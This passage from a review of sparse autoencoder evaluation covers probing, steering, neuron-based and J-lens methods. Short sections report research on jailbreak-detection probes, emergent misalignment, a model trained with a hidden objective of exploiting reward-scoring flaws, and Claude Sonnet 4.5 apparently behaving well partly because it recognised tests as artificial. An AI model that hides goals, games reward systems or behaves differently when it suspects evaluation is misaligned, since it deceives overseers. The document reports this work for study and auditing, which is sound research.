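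Sparse probing tracked the true quality reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs were wide enough to represent. However, its scores reach a ceiling on easy tasks. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the average match between atoms and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The most reliable measure was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the five in ordinary sparse probing and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. It separated four very different SAEs throughout training, but similar SAEs were much harder to separate. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and tested 34 measures. Only seven detected differences between variants that were distinguishable from noise. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were sae-probes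 with one latent, sae-probes with five, and causal editing. On many of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due to chance. Even sae-probes gives no information about the atoms.

### Changing the pipeline

Chanin estimated noise with a fixed scoring procedure, but papers differ in the texts, language models and prompts they use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. They tested SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents in each experiment. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a measure called purity, which tests whether a latent's highest coefficients are exclusive to the described concept.

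For every measure and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent and the design for less than 7 per cent.

The researchers used the intraclass correlation to check whether the same latents score well each time. It is the share of variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means the scores never change, and values below 0.5 are poor.

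| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best from another draw from the same texts about as much as chance would predict. Changing the collection of texts is a less clear test, because a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but the ranking was also unstable between two general collections of web text. Fuzzing scores depended heavily on how the description was worded, which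 is a reason for caution about Heap and colleagues' main result, although they obtained similar curves with detection.

These results cast the most doubt on selecting individual latents by their scores. Averages are more reliable because errors from independent draws largely cancel. Averaging over 250 latents shrinks these errors by a factor of about 16, so a comparison within one paper that uses the same procedure throughout can still be sound. Averaging does not remove differences between collections of texts. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections, a spread far larger than the gaps between designs that papers usually report. Comparing averages from different papers is therefore unsafe unless the papers used the same texts and models. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers repeat the scoring with new draws and report how stable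 the results are.

### Matching latents to labelled concepts

With human labels, a language model doesn't have to generate the descriptions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds labeled with details such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2.

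Their matching score compares the images that have a label with the images on which a latent fires. Since a concept may be split between latents, a label can also be matched to a group of up to three. The method picks the latent that best matches the labelled images, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another latent to match the rest. It stops early if the combined F1 score no longer improves. Suppose one latent fires on 60 of 100 images with blue wings and on nothing else, for an F1 score of 0.75. A second latent that fires only on another 30 of them raises the combined score to 0.95.

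A latent could match a label for the wrong reason, such as a background that often appears with a certain kind of bird. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. If a plain breast becomes spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Their perturbation score is

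score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the added property's latents fire, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed property. A perfect result is 2, and latents that do not respond give 0.

Both scores passed a sanity check that several existing measures failed. When an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs, the matching score dropped clearly and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. A popular measure of whether each latent responds to similar images barely changed. Another, based on predicting labels from latents, separated the conditions on everyday scenes but not on birds. A third, which measures how well the SAE preserves each image's neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

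Wider SAEs match labels better even when untrained, because with more latents, one is more likely to match a label by chance. Sparse probing has the same problem, since it picks the best of tens of thousands of latents. Klotz and colleagues correct the matching score by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. Even after this correction, wider TopK SAEs matched the bird labels better, but their perturbation scores fell sharply. Across SAEs, the two scores agreed fairly well on birds, but on everyday scenes their correlation was close to zero or negative. A good match alone therefore doesn't show that a latent responds to the labelled property.

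The sanity check is easier to pass than the ones described earlier because it uses a completely untrained SAE for comparison. Automated interpretation also passed such a check in Chanin's audit. Comparing against a partly frozen SAE, or an SAE trained on an image network with random weights, would be a harder test. Both new scores also depend only on which latents fire, so shuffling the atoms would not change them.

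## Are the atoms useful for predicting and changing behaviour?

A latent for flattery might help to detect flattery by firing on flattering text. Raising its coefficient might make the model flatter the user. The latent might also work better for detecting or producing flattery than a method that needs no dictionary. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a latent can correlate with a concept without affecting the output, and a latent that does affect the output may still work less well than a written instruction.

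Researchers test for correlation by using a probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a layer's activations. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, while an SAE probe gives weights only to the coefficients of a few latents.

To test for an effect, researchers change one coefficient and leave the rest of the activation alone. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a common way to do this. They compute the SAE's error e = x − x̂, change the coefficient of latent i from z_i to a chosen value α, decode the result and add e back. Everything except the change to latent i cancels, so the new activation is

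x′ = x + (α − z_i)d_i

Researchers ablate a latent by setting α to zero, which removes its contribution, and steer the model towards the concept by setting α to a high value. If z_i is 2, ablation subtracts 2d_i, while steering with α = 5 adds 3d_i. Some studies instead add a fixed multiple of d_i. If the output changes, the model responds to that direction. If it doesn't, another latent may carry the same information, as the "short" latent did for the first letter.

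### Detecting concepts from labelled examples

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They expected SAE probes to have an advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

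The SAE probes used the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers selected 16 or 128 latents by difference in average coefficient, as in sparse probing, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the full activation or its principal components. For each task, the researchers chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, to measure what a practitioner would gain from having an SAE.

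With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve the average score with fewer examples, down to two, or when the share of positive examples ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe had no advantage over logistic regression.

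An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's largest coefficient anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat baselines limited to the last token on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks. When they let the baseline learn which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7 per cent, so much of the apparent benefit had come from using more of the text. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

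### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task with more practical importance. They trained probes on the activations of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). The training set had about 4,000 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen and harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capitals.

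An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers had expected sparse probes to be strongest on those jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

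Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the test prompts resembled the training data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even with a perfect SAE, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap between the probes still counts against SAEs, whether it arises because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE failed to learn it. Marks's objection limits what the result shows about how well SAEs decompose activations, but the linear probe is still the better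 detector of harmful requests because it is more accurate and needs less compute.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test with a language model instead of a person. On two tasks where the test data differed from the training data, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052, which was much less than the score had dropped because of the change in data. One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description was relevant to the task but did not indicate that the latent worked only in English.

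### Steering towards a named concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models towards them. They took 500 concepts from the automated descriptions of published SAE latents for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they generated 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not. The test texts included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

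For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (r) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3/(1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any part is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 points scores 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

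| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that supplied the description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tuning trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, uses labelled texts to learn one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it.

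The low detection score of 0.695 reflects the quality of the descriptions as well as the latents. Each concept came from the description of a particular latent, and that latent was often poor at detecting it. Using the labelled texts to choose a latent instead raised the score to 0.917, barely above the 0.914 achieved by counting the words in each text.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen with labelled texts steered slightly worse than the original ones, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse than either. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength c adds c to an activation's first coordinate, while something unrelated adds n to both coordinates:

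x = (c + n, n)

The ideal detector is (1, −1), because its dot product with x is exactly c. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. If n has the same average with and without the concept, the difference in means gives the correct steering direction, (1, 0).

Difference in means also beat SAE latents in head-to-head comparisons, but by less than the averages suggest: it won on about 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Neither method came close to prompting. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is still a relevant one because a user can nearly always write a prompt.

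### Choosing latents by their effect

The latents in AxBench may have been a poor choice for steering, because their descriptions were based on when they fire. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates what makes a latent fire from how it affects the model's output. Multiplying a latent's atom by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens that the atom promotes most directly. A latent has a high input score if it fires on those tokens, and a high output score if changing it makes the model more likely to produce them. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores did relatively little, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

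Jørgensen and Hansen combined this idea with human labels, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, that users had tagged by topic. For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matched pairs. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

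This is good evidence that some latents steer much better than the AxBench results suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new topics, which were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Their method also chooses topics for which the SAE has a well-matched latent, whereas AxBench specifies the concept first, as a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept would.

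The output score mattered less than expected. Selecting latents without it made steering only modestly worse, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to human labels. Steering worked about equally well with low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs.

Another approach is to steer with several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the best statistical match to a concept are not the best set for steering. Latents whose atoms lie close to a probe's direction tended to be about equally effective, as expected if the SAE had split the concept between them. Adding such latents may therefore help.

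Steering also has side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying latents linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including attacks spread over several messages. Amplifying them also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, even for safe inputs. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking a latent's label than for products.

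### A dictionary made from known attributes

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task for which researchers already understood the model's internal workings fairly well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to groups of attention heads that track which name occurs twice, which occurs once, and which comes first.

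These three attributes are enough to build a dictionary without training an SAE. The vector for the single name being "Mary" is

u_Mary = (average activation when the single name is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

Makelov and colleagues calculated a vector like this for every value of each attribute. The reconstruction is the overall average plus the three vectors that apply to the prompt. To change the single name from Mary to Alex inside the network, one subtracts u_Mary and adds u_Alex. If the dictionary separates the attributes properly, the model should now answer "Alex", and its information about the other name and the order should stay the same.

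The supervised dictionary passed tests of reconstruction and editing, so it shows what a good dictionary can achieve on this task. Some gated and TopK SAEs edited the attributes about as well, although they were trained without attribute labels. This is one of the better results for SAEs, because the comparison measures control and uses a strong baseline. But these SAEs were trained on thousands of task sentences with the same structure, while SAEs for large models are trained on general text. The test also covers only one simple task in a small model, and it requires researchers to know the relevant attributes in advance.

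### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all concern known concepts. (Three of them also wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.) A probe or a prompt works well once someone has named the concept, but neither can list the concepts that might matter, as an SAE can. These concepts need not be new to people. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

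Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text, which members of the same group developed. It fits an SAE to text embeddings, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on headlines or a congressional speaker's party, and has a language model describe them. Researchers can then label the texts for each described concept and check whether the concept predicts the outcome.

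This final check lets the method work even with flawed latents. For example, a latent might fire on only 60 per cent of headlines about protests. Its description can still suggest that protest headlines get more clicks, and the check then tests this using labels for all the headlines, including those the latent missed.

The comparison also included simpler methods: selecting dimensions of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models and counts of short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the best evidence that SAEs help with discovery, although an independent comparison would be stronger. The result provides little information about how a network works, because the method uses the embeddings only to organise the texts.

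Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to study a model as it wrote a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. By changing these units, the researchers confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. A probe could also have detected "rabbit" at that point, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

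Smith and colleagues reported success with only one use of SAEs, finding faults in datasets. Only the harmless prompts in their data included questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones. The researchers removed this and similar clues before training their probes. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the main comparison may understate the value of having an SAE.

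Linear probes, which are simpler, can also be used in this way. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text by responding to full stops, because more of the AI texts ended with one. When they ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Both methods also revealed ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. However, a classifier using a single SAE latent was right about these mislabelled sentences more often than the linear probe, perhaps because a classifier with only one latent is less able to learn the errors in the labels.

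*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes a tool for searching a long list of latents. The tool arranged the descriptions of 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2 on a map, from broad groups down to individual latents. It found rare latents, such as one for dashes and list markers, but the study did not compare it with a simpler search. Because the tool groups latents by their descriptions, any errors in the descriptions carry over to the map.

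### Comparing and auditing models

An SAE can also help find differences between models. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a study that used latents to compare the outputs of two versions of OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings in historical texts. Nick Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared this general approach with having a language model read the texts and list differences. They found larger differences with the SAE, at between an eighth and half the cost.

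In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Several latents became more active after such training. The researchers could increase or reduce the misalignment using the most influential one, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, and its activity helped predict which models would be misaligned.

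This behaviour can be controlled without an SAE. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for misalignment in a Qwen model by subtracting average activations, and removing that direction greatly reduced the misaligned answers. The two groups used different models, so their results do not show which method controls the behaviour better. Subtraction requires examples of misaligned answers, and a single direction is less informative about what the model has learned than a latent whose examples come from morally dubious characters.

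The value of SAEs in audits is similarly hard to isolate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

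Anthropic used SAE latents to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Latents related to fake or suspicious content had become more active in safety tests as training progressed. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests as artificial. The SAE helped the researchers find which changes to investigate. Once auditors suspect that a model recognises tests, they can check for this without an SAE, using a direction computed from contrasting examples.

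### Has interest fallen too far?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research after its results, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. Its reasons also included failures in steering and in removing knowledge, known faults such as absorption, and how rarely SAEs had beaten good baselines. It still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

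agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, considers the wider loss of interest an overcorrection. The essay argues that SAEs already find many interpretable concepts, that poor automated descriptions cause some of the bad results, and that better designs could draw on earlier tokens or on other theories of how networks represent concepts. It also concedes that SAEs had not helped with the writer's own research. These are reasons to keep developing the method, but they do not show that existing SAEs are useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the 113-task study, draws the same distinction.

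Goodfire argues that the probing studies may have undervalued SAEs by using clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This fairly describes many benchmark tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues also ran tests with wrong labels and altered data, and the DeepMind study was mainly about unfamiliar prompts.

As of 2026, researchers remain divided. Jørgensen and Hansen conclude that SAEs can partly live up to the early hopes but are not a cure-all. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods in general are suited to the most serious safety failures, such as a model deceiving its evaluators.

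The disagreement is partly about what interpretability is for. Marks expects only about 35 per cent of its value to come from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and much of the rest to come from cases where no available data can separate a wanted behaviour from an unwanted one. For example, if every doctor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier cannot learn from the labels alone to use profession and ignore gender. Someone who can read the latents' descriptions could remove the ones about gender. However, a simpler method that deletes gendered words from the texts worked well in this case, and Marks became less confident that the latent-based method would succeed on harder problems.

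## Do other units describe a layer better?

Researchers fit dictionaries because they assume a network has no readable units of its own. In 2026 several groups challenged this assumption. Some used neurons as the units again. Others chose directions by their effect on the output, replaced the coefficients with written descriptions, or decomposed the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

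An MLP already computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Neuron i produces a number a_i and adds that multiple of its output vector w_i to the residual stream. Leaving out any constant term,

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

This sum has the form of a dictionary, with the neurons' output vectors as atoms and their values as coefficients. It is exact, so there is no reconstruction error, and the dictionary isn't trained separately, so it can't vary between training runs for the same network. The open questions are whether only a few neurons matter at a time and whether people can describe them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

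In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, in the image network InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

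The main evidence comes from changing InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its original last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent were, even though the model size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different kinds had their own neurons. Under superposition, we would instead expect a network short of neurons to combine unrelated things.

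This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main cause of the mess in InceptionV1, since removing it did not require more neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, for which Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treated a neuron's positive and negative values, its two "poles", as separate units. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which used weaker tools on an older model, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

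The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But someone looking for a link between two uses of a neuron can nearly always find one. Following the neuron through training is a better test, because the intermediate steps must appear in the right order. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages change with the thresholds.

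### Testing the neurons of one large model

A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert always runs. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' values to zero on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

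They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's firings into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The analysis includes random directions as a baseline, which matters because even random detectors can look meaningful, as Korznikov and colleagues found for SAEs.

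AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. A judge given a description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts 95 per cent of the time. Detection against random text is an easy test, as it was for SAE latents, but two other results are more convincing. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised accidental features of the top examples.

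Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their descriptions also work best when a neuron fires strongly, and SAE latents are likewise easiest to describe when they fire strongly.

### Replies to Goodfire

The sparsity result came from one model, so the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

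| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3, but the number rises. The largest Gemma, with 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas an SAE usually describes a layer with tens or hundreds of latents. This comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because the whole network has to run on only the neurons that are kept, while most SAE studies replace one layer at a time. With so many neurons, a complete account of what a large model does on a single token would be very long, although the number needed does not make any one neuron harder to interpret.

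inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Counting it, their procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8. The router may flatter the expert neurons as well. In two other mixture-of-experts models, these neurons seemed selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

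*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection. It argues that neuron descriptions need testing on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability matters most for behaviour nobody expected. The post also suggests a useful standard, which is whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

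Even if every neuron is readable, a list of neurons does not fully describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and also receives the output of the attention blocks. Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in the stream either. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write into a stream of 768 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Unless most of those neurons write the same few things, the stream has more meaningful directions than dimensions, which is what superposition means. Cammarata's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that neurons themselves are arbitrary mixtures.

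### Directions defined by their effect

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron outputs instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. An automated description of when it fires does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

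*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that neurons chosen with the help of such readings detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. SAE latents show the same pattern in detection but compare less well with trained methods in steering, and they require a fitted dictionary.

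Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. It computes that direction from how a small change in the layer's activation would change the model's tendency to produce the token, now or later in the text.

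The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the method computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ gives one vector per token. The average matters because the Jacobian for a single text would also reflect how that text happens to use a concept.

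Suppose the unembedding matrix scores "rabbit" by the first coordinate of the final activation, and the later layers, on average, set this coordinate to half of the second coordinate at layer ℓ. The J-lens direction for "rabbit" is then (0, 0.5), and an activation of (0, 4) gets a score of 2. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation at layer ℓ, so it would use the first coordinate and give "rabbit" a score of zero. The two methods mostly agree in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

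The J-lens vectors also form a dictionary, because they outnumber the dimensions of the activations. The researchers use gradient pursuit to approximate an activation as a sparse non-negative combination of at most about 25 of these vectors. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. Unlike the atoms of an SAE, the J-lens vectors are not trained to reconstruct activations, and each is already labeled with its token.

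The J-space reconstructs Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations very poorly, never accounting for more than 10 per cent of their variance. Its effect on what the model reports is much larger. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the chosen item's J-lens vector with another item's, such as soccer's with rugby's, this brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

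They then split each ordinary concept vector, computed from average activations, into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but exchanging it worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

There are two reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. First, the method picks directions for their influence on output tokens, so that influence is expected. Second, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6.5 per cent of the squared length has about a quarter of the full length, so the test enlarged it roughly fourfold while leaving the remainder almost unchanged. The test therefore shows which directions have more effect at a given length, not how much each part contributes at its natural size. In a more informative check, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates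 fixed. The remainder then lost its small effect completely, so it had been acting through the J-space.

The J-space also seems to matter for more than naming things. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The way they built the lens does not guarantee this result. The result fits the earlier warning that explained variance can miss the part of an activation that the output depends on.

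The lens covers only concepts that have a single token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the method, runs it on the open models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 and finds that the computed sensitivities agree with direct measurements to within 1 or 2 per cent. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, reports that the directions for 4,096 common tokens spread over only 200 to 600 effective dimensions, so many of them are close to redundant. Two fits on the same model had a CKA similarity of about 0.997, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for different models. The same-model similarity is much higher than SAEs achieve across seeds, but it is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful, since both fits estimate the same average.

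Elie also tested whether a change in the middle layers keeps affecting the output for a long time, as one would expect of something the model "holds in mind". The effect appeared to level off in texts of 128 tokens, but it kept fading with distance in texts of 4,096 tokens. Elie says an AI agent did the work almost autonomously, directed by a non-expert, so these results are best treated as leads for further study.

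### Descriptions in place of coefficients

A J-lens reading is a list of single words, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into text, and a second, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction ĥ from the text alone. The text takes the place of an SAE's coefficients, and the error is again the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

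Both models begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that produced the activation. A verbalizer that has never met an activation as input writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the source texts. This alone explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. The main training then repeats these steps:

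1. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a low error more likely.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to lower the error on the same descriptions.

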